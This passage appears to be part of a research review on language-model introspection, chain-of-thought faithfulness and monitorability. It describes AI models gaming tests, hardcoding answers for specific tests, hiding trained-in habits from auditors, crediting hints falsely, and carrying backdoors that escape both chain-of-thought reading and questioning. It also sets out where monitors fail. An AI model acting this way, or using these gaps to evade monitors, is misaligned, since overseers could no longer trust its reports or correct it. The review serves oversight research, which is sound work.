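Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made the comparison with a trained outsider in *Looking Inward*. They asked models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might have to give the second character of the reply it would write if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing any reasoning, and the researchers checked its answer by giving the model the actual prompt in a separate conversation.

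Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on kinds of prompt left out of training.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting itself, which suggests that its low score on Llama wasn't due to a general weakness at the task. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time, so each model predicted itself better than the other did, by 16.7 points for Llama and 12.8 for GPT-4o. Training GPT-4o on more examples didn't help much, as its accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about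 10,000 examples.

A model might predict itself well because it has memorised facts about its behaviour. To test this, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies, which changed how it replied to other prompts too. The new training data contained no questions about the model's own behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, whereas a model relying on memorised facts would have matched the old behaviour more often.

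Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use self-simulation, meaning that a model first works out internally what it would write and then identifies the second character of that text. This would explain why the models failed at questions about longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a model can't compose a whole story in one pass through its layers.

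Whether self-simulation meets Song and colleagues' standard is debatable. An outsider who can run Llama could give it the prompt and read off the second character, using roughly the same amount of computation. Binder and colleagues accept that their tasks therefore have no practical use. Song and colleagues nonetheless cite the experiment as evidence of privileged access, though the access is privileged only relative to outsiders who can't run the model.

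The test closest to chain-of-thought faithfulness showed no advantage for self-prediction. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint, or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?", would influence their answers. On the follow-up questions, Llama predicted its own changes with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% expected from guessing, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's changes with 76.5% accuracy.

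### Training models to explain their own computation

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues extended the comparison from a model's replies to its internal workings. Their "privileged access hypothesis" is that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list it among the field's four core hypotheses.

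The researchers used standard interpretability methods to produce correct answers for three tasks, then trained models to give those answers:

- In the feature task, a model describes what kind of text activates a given feature of Llama 3.1 8B.
- In the activation patching task, the researchers take activations from one sentence, such as "Rome is the capital of", and put them into another, such as "Paris is the capital of". The model predicts whether the next word will change, and to what.
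- In the input ablation task, they remove a hint from a multiple-choice question. The model predicts whether the answer will change, and to what.

In the feature task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 at describing its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 at describing Llama's. Copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5. But the earlier Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 on Llama 3.1 8B's features, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further training as an assistant scored 77.1. Given the size of the errors, both tie with Llama 3.1 8B's own score, so similar models share its advantage.

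This is probably because the researchers insert a feature's list of numbers into the explaining model's input as though it were a word. A close relative of Llama 3.1 8B represents things in nearly the same format as that model, while Qwen has to learn a translation. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B also needed a translation. It scored 63.9 when it learned one from scratch and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the translation to align the two models' activations. Li and colleagues suggest that similarity between activations predicts how well one model can explain another.

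Format may also have helped in the patching task, where the explaining model again receives a list of numbers. Qwen3-8B's explanations of itself in this task were exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B's explanations of Qwen.

The hint task avoids this problem because it is entirely text, and it produced the largest margin of the three. Qwen's predictions about itself were exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama's predictions about Qwen, a margin of 25.3 points. Without training, Qwen got only 8.9% right, mostly because it rarely said that removing the hint would change its answer.

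This is the same question that the hint test is used to answer about a chain of thought, and here the model does have information that a trained outsider lacks. But Qwen, like the model that Guo and colleagues trained, might be working out from scratch how it would answer without the hint.

### Explanations that help others predict

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary explanations from 18 models without special training. They count an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model reads a patient's profile, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. Another model then predicts what the first will say about a patient who differs in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it.

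Their score, the normalised simulatability gain, is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics, the gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

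The explanations included both reasoning written before the answer, which could have shaped it, and self-reports written afterward, which could not. The conclusions held when the researchers used the models' chains of thought as the explanations. However, the experiment's score doesn't depend on whether the answer relied on the explanation.

To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In all five families, the model's own explanations helped more. The margins ranged from 1.7 points for Google's Gemma 3 models to 4.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and all were clearly above zero. The model's own explanations helped more even when the outside model was stronger.

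These margins are small. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations, so an outsider's explanation gave nearly nine tenths of the benefit. If predictors start at 70% accuracy, that difference means about one more correct prediction in every hundred. Another model could have provided most of the useful information in these explanations, much as Nisbett and Wilson found with people.

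Even the small remainder may not come from introspection. Most of the models reason privately before they answer, and their explanations may draw on that reasoning, which the outsider cannot see. Gemma 3 models don't reason first, and Mayne and colleagues take these models' 1.7-point margin as evidence of an "introspection effect". But in a summary for a general audience, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say that models may simply have learned facts about themselves during training.

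*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also warns that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model just because the two models differ. A doctor who believes that cholesterol matters more than age will probably diagnose by cholesterol and also cite it as the reason. That reason will fit the doctor's diagnoses better than a colleague's reason would, even if the doctor never examines how they reached a particular diagnosis. Gemma's beliefs about heart disease could link its answers to its explanations in the same way. The outsiders here were also at a disadvantage because, unlike Binder and colleagues' outsiders, they had not been trained on the target model's behaviour.

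### No advantage on ordinary conversations

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for causes of unexpected behaviour in real conversations. In one, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script and misstated the range of numbers returned by a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after an AI investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, so the misleading names had evidently caused the error.

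The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions. A model sees a conversation and its own reply, then predicts whether a particular edit to the prompt would change a particular behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 23,944 questions about itself and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions about Qwen. They then did the reverse, with questions about Llama. On 1,497 new questions about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama, neither model explained itself better than the other model explained it. All four trained models came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model that had read the conversation but had no training on the target's behaviour.

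This comparison is fair because the model and the outsider had the same evidence and the researchers ran it in both directions. Its result is hard to reconcile with the hint task in Li and colleagues' experiment, which found a margin of 25.3 points with the same pair of models.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in what a model would have to work out about itself.

| Experiment | Margin in points | What the model would have to work out |
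|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, short replies | +12.8 and +16.7 | A short reply, then one property of it |
| Binder and colleagues, follow-up questions | −2.0 | Whether it would change its answer under pressure |
| Li and colleagues, hints | +25.3 | Its one-token answer without the hint |
| Mayne and colleagues, explanations | +1.7 to +4.3 (in gain) | The criteria behind a decision between two options |
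| Karvonen and colleagues, edited prompts | None found | How an edit would change a reply, usually a longer one |

Self-simulation could explain much of this pattern. Qwen can work out a one-token answer in a single pass, so it can compare its answers with and without a hint. It can't compose a long explanation of a script in one pass, let alone for two versions of the prompt. If the advantage comes from simulation, it should disappear for long replies, as it did for Karvonen and colleagues.

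How unusual the target's behaviour is probably matters too. To predict the second character of Llama's reply, an outsider has to know Llama's particular choice of words. Whether Llama will change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may depend mostly on things that affect many models, such as how hard the question is. An outsider can learn those from examples, so privileged access would add little. This might explain the negative result in *Looking Inward*, which self-simulation alone does not explain well.

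Karvonen and colleagues' choice of questions may have reduced any advantage the model had over an outsider for the same reason. They filtered out cases in which small changes of wording altered the reply with no obvious cause, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna. A model might predict such arbitrary choices better than an outsider could. The researchers report that their main conclusions stayed the same without the filters, so the filtering is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

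Scoring accounts for some of the gap. Li and colleagues' 25.3-point margin comes from a measure that requires the model to say whether the answer will change and to name the new answer. Scored only on whether the answer will change, which is closer to what Karvonen and colleagues asked, Qwen got 87.0 and Llama got 70.5. That margin of 16.5 points is smaller but still large.

Karvonen and colleagues offer two explanations of their own. Privileged access may be fragile and appear only under some conditions, or a model may have to learn the target's general habits from examples before it starts using private information. When the conversations are varied, nearly 24,000 examples might not be enough to learn those habits. Researchers could separate this second explanation from self-simulation by keeping the varied conversations and the amount of training the same but limiting replies to one word.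 If the margin returned, reply length would be the more likely cause.

### Whether faithful explanation requires introspection

A model's explanations can be accurate even when the margin is zero. About three quarters of the time, Llama was right about whether it would change its answer, and the models that Karvonen and colleagues trained roughly matched Opus. If an explanation is faithful whenever it correctly identifies what caused an answer, a model can often give faithful explanations without any demonstrated ability to introspect. It can infer the cause from the prompt and its reply, as the simple classifiers in Singh and colleagues' experiments inferred their answers from the input.

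People who require explanations to be grounded will not accept this, because a correct inference from the transcript need not depend on the process it describes. A zero margin doesn't show whether an explanation is grounded, because the model might use its internal states to reach an answer that the outsider reaches by inference. Nisbett and Wilson faced the same objection in 1981.

A model's advantage over an outsider doesn't settle whether it can look back at how it reached a particular answer. In *Looking Inward*, the model had not yet replied to the hypothetical prompt, so it had no earlier process to look back on. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training had slightly changed the model that gave the explanations, while the correct answers came from the original model. Both experiments show only that a model can carry useful information about how a model like itself behaves.

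Chains of thought complicate the comparison further because outsiders can read them. In the triangle problem, anyone can read the written 13 and see where the final 30 came from. An outsider who has read a complete and faithful chain of thought should be able to explain the answer as well as the model can, which pushes the margin towards zero. Introspection could add something only about causes that the text leaves out.

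To test whether models can report those causes, researchers would need cases where the visible text is the same but the cause differs. They could take a model that answers B after a hint, block the hint's influence inside the network in half the runs, and keep only the questions where the model still answers B. An outsider who sees only the text would have to give the same explanation for both kinds of run, and would be right half the time. If the model did better than that when asked whether the hint had influenced it, the extra accuracy would have to come from information inside the model that isn't in the text.

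## Whether training or scale improves both together

If chain-of-thought faithfulness and introspective accuracy are one problem, training that improves one should improve the other. Developers could then save a lot of work by training whichever kind of text is easier to check. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* argues for training models so that whatever they write about themselves matches their internals and behaviour. It treats chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions as two places where models currently fail to do this.

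But training one could also have no effect on the other, help in one direction only, or do harm.

| Hypothesis | After training chains of thought to disclose hints | After training self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| One problem | Self-reports become more accurate | Chains of thought disclose more |
| Two problems | Self-reports stay the same | Chains of thought stay the same |
| One-way transfer | Self-reports stay the same | Chains of thought disclose more |
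| Trade-off | Self-reports become less accurate | Chains of thought disclose less |

One-way transfer could also run in the opposite direction, but the direction in the table seems more likely. A model that can tell when a hint changed its answer has that information to disclose, whereas learning to mention hints may only teach a model to notice them in the prompt. A trade-off could arise if a model learned to make admissions in one place but not the other. We can't tell from the published figures on Google's accidental penalty whether this happened there.

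Training that makes a model's chain of thought more faithful could improve its self-reports without improving its ability to introspect, which would be easy to mistake for transfer. Suppose the model learns to write "the professor prefers A, so I will choose A" in its reasoning. If someone later asks why it chose A, the model can answer correctly by rereading that sentence. To test whether introspection also improved, researchers would need to delete the chain of thought before asking.

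### Training chains of thought to disclose hints

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) is the most direct attempt to train disclosure. A model answers a two-option question with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and the answer and predicts what the first model would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. The researchers then train the first model towards the successful versions and away from the failed ones.

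They don't train the model to ignore hints. It can go on deferring to professors as long as its reasoning shows when it does. It also has to avoid blaming a hint that made no difference, so the score combines two rates:

score = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator labels as hint-driven, and specificity is the share of other answers that it labels as not hint-driven. A simulator that never labels an answer as hint-driven has a recall of 0, and therefore a score of 0.

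Training raised this score by 31 to 48 percentage points for GPT-OSS 120B on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from what the model wrote in its reasoning.

In one example, a woman asks whether eating the last donut, which her husband had been saving, was really a big deal, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model noted her opinion, argued that eating the donut was minor, and answered no. After training, it argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, said it would adjust its response to fit her view, and answered no.

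The improvement was narrow, although it looks like a model reporting its own reasons. It carried over to new hints in favour of an option, but hardly at all to hints against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% on hints in favour and from 53% to 57% on hints against. Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary variations of a question, with no planted hints, and the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points. Training on hints did not help with these variations, nor did training on the variations help with hints.

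A model that had learned to detect what was driving its answers should have handled both types of hint. The training seems to have taught something more specific, perhaps to check the prompt for endorsements and judge whether they mattered. Hase and Potts trained and measured disclosure but did not test self-reports, and they leave open whether the method could produce deeper "introspective" abilities.

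### Training self-reports to follow behaviour

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a hint, and they also measured self-reports. During training, they penalised the model for drifting from its original answers. It still drifted a little, so some of the training examples described behaviour the model no longer had.

Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it. The correct explanation was that removing the hint would change its answer to B. If the trained model answers B either way, the correct explanation is now that removing the hint would not change its answer. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Without the penalty for drifting,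 the explanations matched the original model better than the current one.

The researchers also trained the model to answer questions made of invented words, without showing it any explanations of those answers. For 90.5% of these questions, it then correctly explained the effect of a hint. A version not trained on the invented questions predicted the new model's behaviour on them no better than chance.

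This is what a grounded self-report should do, but it isn't yet clear what makes the training work. The effect disappeared when the researchers randomly corrupted the explanations until only about 60% matched the model's current behaviour. Yet it still appeared when all the explanations came from Llama, even though these agreed with Qwen's on just 53% of questions. Guo and colleagues also report that varying the learning rate gave evidence against their account.

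The models in these experiments explained themselves without writing a chain of thought. Guo and colleagues say this is how their work differs from Hase and Potts's, and their main experiments don't test whether the trained models would disclose more when they do reason in writing.

### Training models to describe lasting habits

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as downplaying fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one small set of added weights, the introspection adapter, that makes any of these versions describe its own habit.

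They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have concerning habits and were further trained not to confess them. Given ten guesses per model, an AI investigator using the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. They also tested the adapter on a model with 52 habits, all of them ways to exploit the system that scored its replies. With the adapter, this model admitted to 16 of them, up from 2 without it, but it never stated the goal that connected the habits.

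The adapter often produces false reports. It tends to make models claim some of the habits it was trained on even when they have none of them. The success rate on AuditBench hides much of this, because an investigator with ten guesses can succeed even if several are wrong. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense.

A report such as "I downplay fire risks" also doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer, which is what a hint test is about. Researchers attach the adapter only when they want a report, so it doesn't change the model's ordinary reasoning. To look for transfer, they would have to leave it attached during a hint test, which the main experiments did not include.

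### How far self-report training carries

Training models on one kind of self-report can improve others. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained models to report how heavily they weighted different factors in their choices, and this also improved their reports about preferences the training had not covered. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to admit simple factual mistakes also admitted to hidden objectives.

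Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to real conversations would change their replies. Without any training on hints, the models also became better at saying whether removing a hint would change their answer. That question mentions the hint, so the researchers also trained models to give open-ended explanations and then asked them why they had chosen an answer. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy in crediting the hint rose from 59% to 68%, while an 8-billion-parameter one did not improve.

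The open-ended question is closer to what a chain of thought has to do, since the model must bring up the hint itself. *Self-Interpretability* similarly distinguishes its own experiments, which test what models can report, from studies of chains of thought, which usually test what models mention spontaneously. If training on explanations doesn't reliably get a small model to name a hint when asked for its reasons, it seems less likely to do so when nobody asks. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that frontier models' performance didn't readily carry over from one introspective task to another.

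### The nearest thing to a transfer test

In November 2026, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reported that training one role in a model improved another. The researchers added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights but answers questions about the assistant in the third person, such as whether the assistant lied or was trying to game a test. They trained the observer for accuracy and used a separate training signal to keep the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

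The assistant's own answers to follow-up questions also became more accurate. Their average AUROC over five evaluations rose from 0.776 to 0.892, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An outside model that read only the transcripts improved much less, from 0.828 to 0.848, so most of the gain probably didn't come from the assistant's behaviour becoming more obvious. The observer's ability to report may have carried over to the assistant, or the training may have made the assistant's activations easier to read. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

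This is evidence of transfer between two kinds of self-report, but not of transfer to chains of thought, because the researchers turned reasoning off when they generated the transcripts. Most methods also got worse at detecting reward hacking and fabricated claims, which the averages hide.

### Reasoning that stays the same when the answer changes

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (May 2026) measures both written reasoning and a simple self-report in the same replies. Eight models received 200 factual questions, each with a document that contradicted the correct answer. The models reasoned step by step, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered. In one condition, the document arrived after the model's first answer. In another, the models were told in the prompt to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

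In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers under the two conditions, but its reasoning barely changed. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two chains of thought had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the answers agreed and 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki both times as an astronomer who found a comet and taught guitar, but it accepted the document's claim that he was a politician under one condition and rejected it under the other.

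This result is weaker than it looks because the study removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. Those phrases are the most likely to disclose why the model changed its answer, so removing them was bound to make the texts look more alike.

The confidence ratings contained some information about the models' prior knowledge. For obscure topics, models were slightly more confident when they had prior knowledge of the fact (correlation 0.134, or about 2% of the variation), and less confident models were more likely to follow the document. The study expressly doesn't claim that its "introspective faithfulness" is causal. It never changed the reasoning or the confidence rating to see whether the answer would change too. The rating also came after the reasoning, so a model could have based it on what it had just written.

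The study gives both results for each model, so they can be roughly compared. Across the eight models, how much the reasoning changed with the answer has a correlation of about 0.53 with how strongly low confidence predicted following the document. Without the two versions of Claude, the correlation is about −0.1. Some models also contributed as few as three pairs of opposite answers, so these figures are almost no evidence about whether the two properties go together.

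### Why trends with model size don't settle it

No known study gives the same models both a hint test and an introspection test such as concept injection. Combining separate studies is a poor substitute, partly because scores depend so much on the method. Disclosure rates for DeepSeek R1, for example, vary widely for this reason.

Trends with model size look more promising at first. Hase and Potts trained several sizes of Qwen3 for disclosure, and Shenoy and colleagues trained several sizes to report implanted habits.

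| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure score before training | 35% (4 billion parameters) | 35% (235 billion) |
| Disclosure score after training | 61% | 70% |
| Habits reported before training | Under 10% (0.6 billion) | Under 10% (14 billion) |
| Habits reported after training | 37.7% | 77.3% |

In both cases, model size made little difference before training, but the largest model did better than the smallest afterward. One might expect this pattern if disclosure and self-report were the same skill, but two unrelated skills would probably show it too, because larger models tend to learn most things better from the same examples.

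Other results don't show the same pattern. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, accurate reports of learned preferences appeared without any self-report training, but only in the 32-billion-parameter model. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models chose well, but their reports tended to be the opposite of their choices. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Young's test of 12 open-weight models as evidence that training method predicts hint disclosure better than model size does.

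It is also unclear whether reasoning training improves faithfulness and introspective accuracy together. *RFEval* (2026) tested whether 12 reasoning models' answers followed from their written reasoning and depended on it. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, sometimes made models less faithful even when their accuracy stayed the same. In OLMo, the training stage that mattered for reporting injected concepts was the one that used pairs of better and worse replies. These studies used different models and measured different things, so they can't show that reasoning training affects the two properties differently.

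Even a clear shared trend could come entirely from general capability. Suppose that, across many models, capability has a correlation of 0.7 with disclosure and 0.7 with introspective accuracy, and that nothing else connects the two. They will still have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, with each other. Researchers can remove this effect by calculating a partial correlation:

partial correlation = (r_DI − r_DC × r_IC) / √((1 − r_DC²)(1 − r_IC²))

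Here D is disclosure, I is introspective accuracy, C is capability, and r is the correlation between the two properties in its subscript. In the example, the numerator is 0.49 − 0.49, so the partial correlation is 0. With 12 models, as in Young's study, a partial correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level. A comparison between models would therefore need far more than 12 models and a good measure of capability.

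Training copies of one model would be easier, because they all start with the same capability. Researchers could train one copy to disclose hints, another to report how hints affect it, and a third on an unrelated task. They could then give every copy three tests: a hint test, questions about hints with the chain of thought deleted, and concept injection. The injection test matters most, because a model could learn from either kind of hint training that hints tend to sway it, and repeat this without introspecting. For part of the experiment, researchers could use the small version of Hase and Potts's training, which takes about two and a half hours and costs $6.25.

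## What each one tells a monitor about the other

Overseers of AI systems can't wait for that experiment before deciding how much to rely on each kind of evidence. Suppose an AI agent repairing a company's software reports that all the tests now pass. An overseer who suspects the agent tampered with the tests can read its chain of thought or ask it what it did. If the chain of thought looks innocent, is it worth asking the agent as well? And if the agent lies when asked, should the overseer stop trusting its chains of thought?

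### How monitorability differs from faithfulness

Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, includes the system's actions and outputs in that evidence, so the chain of thought is only one part of it.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) defines monitorability in a measurable way, as how accurately a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a chosen property of a model's actions. The property might be the reason for an answer (such as a hint), a step the model took (such as using a certain theorem), or a feature of the result (such as code that cheats).

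Faithfulness depends only on the chain of thought and the computation behind it, whereas monitorability also depends on the monitor and on what the overseer wants to know. Suppose the software agent writes, "The date function is hard to fix, but the tests only use three dates, so I'll return the right output for those." A strict test of faithfulness might fail this because it leaves out why the agent found the function hard and what else it considered, but the overseer has learned what they needed to know. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a missing hint may show only that a chain of thought is incomplete. A monitor still has to determine whether the missing part mattered.

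A chain of thought can also be faithful but of little use to a monitor, for example if it accurately describes a calculation that the monitor can't follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats faithfulness and usefulness to a monitor as distinct properties. It leaves to separate tests the possibility that a model plans a safe reply and then produces a harmful one.

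Guan and colleagues found that most of the frontier models they tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only the model's actions, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. But a long chain of thought can still be incomplete, as Anthropic's hint tests showed.

### Unfaithful chains of thought that still gave the model away

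METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested how much a monitor can learn from a chain of thought that fails the hint test (Amy Deng, Sydney Von Arx et al., *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025).

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten earlier attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The model had to supply a whole number each time, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. With multiple-choice questions, it is harder to tell whether a correct answer came from the clue. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a set of multiple-choice science questions twice without clues, it got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time.

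The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to puzzles. To measure how hard a clue was, the researchers asked the model to solve it without any reasoning. They classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model gave the right answer no more than 1% of the time.

They scored the chains of thought in two ways. Strict faithfulness requires the model to acknowledge that it used the clue. Relaxed faithfulness also accepts a chain of thought that shows every major step needed to work out the clue. In one example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, adds 7 to the 16, and answers 23. This fails the strict test because the model credits a dream instead of the clue, but it passes the relaxed test because all the arithmetic is there. The remark about the dream is a false self-report, but the arithmetic is still good evidence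 of what the model did.

The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even on hard clues, but they almost never failed the relaxed standard when the clue required a chain of thought. In 21,272 such replies, the researchers found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

The researchers also tested whether OpenAI's o3 could detect when a model had used a clue. o3 read the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the replies that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Chains of thought were often unfaithful when the clues were so easy that the model never needed to reason about them, but o3 still detected 99% of clue use on average in these cases. This is probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when the working doesn't lead to it.

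That explanation also points to a weakness in the experiment. The clue-using replies came from problems the model couldn't solve and the others from problems it could, so o3 may have been responding partly to the problems' difficulty. The researchers had also told the models firmly to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. METR acknowledges that the two sets of prompts differed and that the task was artificial.

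A monitor with o3's error rates would also raise mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. If a model took 100,000 actions and 100 of them were misconduct, the monitor would catch 99 but also flag about 3,800 innocent actions, so only about one alarm in 39 would be real.

### Influences that need no written reasoning

METR expected its result to hold for complex behaviour but warned that simple behaviour might leave no trace in the text. One of its examples is a model that considers a protected characteristic, such as sex, when it reviews a CV.

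*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in medical diagnosis, even on cases that the models could not diagnose without reasoning. The researchers tested four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. In their thyroid task, a model reads a patient's details and laboratory results and chooses among several diagnoses. They counted the chain of thought as necessary if the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1% when made to answer without reasoning first.

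To find out how often a detail such as the patient's sex should appear in the reasoning, they compared the model's answers with and without it. Let *p*₁ be the share of attempts that reach the correct diagnosis when the detail is present, and *p*₀ the share when it is absent. The smallest fraction of correct answers that the detail must have influenced is then:

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

If the model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, *R* is 0.10/0.50, or 20%. At least 20% of the chains of thought behind correct answers should then mention the detail's influence. If only 2% do, the monitorability score is 0.02/0.20, or 0.1, where 1 is a pass. Guan and colleagues had earlier used the same fraction. They also counted how often a monitor correctly finds nothing, because a monitor that flagged every case would never miss one.

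On the hard diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required reasoning, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need to write out only part of a task. For example, it might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but then take the patient's age into account in a single pass through its layers. An influence can also slightly bias many written steps without being the subject of any of them. Korbak and colleagues' argument that hard tasks force reasoning into text therefore applies to a monitor's question only if what the monitor is looking for has to be worked out in writing. This was true of METR's harder clues but apparently not of the patient's sex.

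Bürger and colleagues suspect that chains of thought become monitorable once a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the monitored property, but they haven't tested this. Their result also doesn't involve misconduct, since sex is a legitimate thing to consider in a diagnosis. A model might be more likely to mention a factor that seemed out of place. Because the method compares rates, it can show that many chains of thought omitted an influence, but not which ones.

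### Training a model to confess

An overseer who finds nothing wrong in the chain of thought can still ask the model whether it misbehaved. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to answer such questions truthfully. After the model answers a prompt, it receives a request for a confession, which should be a full account of whether it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions.

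The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it. The method works only if telling the truth is easier than inventing a story that would fool the grader. The researchers state this assumption and found some support for it, particularly for flagrant misconduct.

The model was tested in situations unlike its training, including ones designed to get it to make up facts, break instructions, scheme and hack rewards. On average, it misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of misconduct that asking missed also depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 22% of cases, asking missed a fifth of the misconduct, and if it misbehaved in 8.8%, asking missed half.

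The model often admitted its misconduct when it had lied or left something out of its answer, and training made its confessions only modestly more honest. A good confession may also require little introspection, since an agent can usually tell from rereading the transcript whether it deleted a test or ignored a word limit. High scores on such questions show that a model is willing to tell the truth about its conduct, but they are much weaker evidence that it knows why it acted that way.

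The difference matters most for misconduct that a model doesn't recognise in itself. Jordan Taylor of UK AISI, introducing the institute's report *Loss of Oversight* (2026), writes that overseers can usually catch a model that misbehaves deliberately, for example by reading its chain of thought or because it admits what it did. Problems the model has no introspective awareness of are usually much harder to catch. One example is an isolated backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If nothing about the trigger reaches the part of the computation that produces text, reading the chain of thought and asking the model will probably both fail.

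### How much a second source adds

The value of asking a model about its behavior therefore depends on whether it catches the cases that reading its chain of thought misses. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times. Reading its chain of thought misses 40 of the cases, and asking it afterwards misses 50. These figures don't determine how many cases both methods miss.

| How the failures overlap | Reading misses, asking catches | Both miss |
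|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 40 | 0 |
| Independent | 20 | 20 |
| As much as possible | 0 | 40 |

If the failures are independent, asking misses half of the 40 cases that reading missed, the same share it misses overall, so 20% of all cases get past both methods. If the failures overlap as much as possible, asking fails in every case where reading failed. Then 40% get past both, and the overseer gains nothing by asking.

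In between, the share that both miss depends on the correlation between the failures. If reading misses a share *a*, asking misses a share *b*, and the correlation is *r*, then:

share missed by both = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

With a correlation of 0.4, both miss about 30%, which halves the benefit that asking would have had if the failures were independent.

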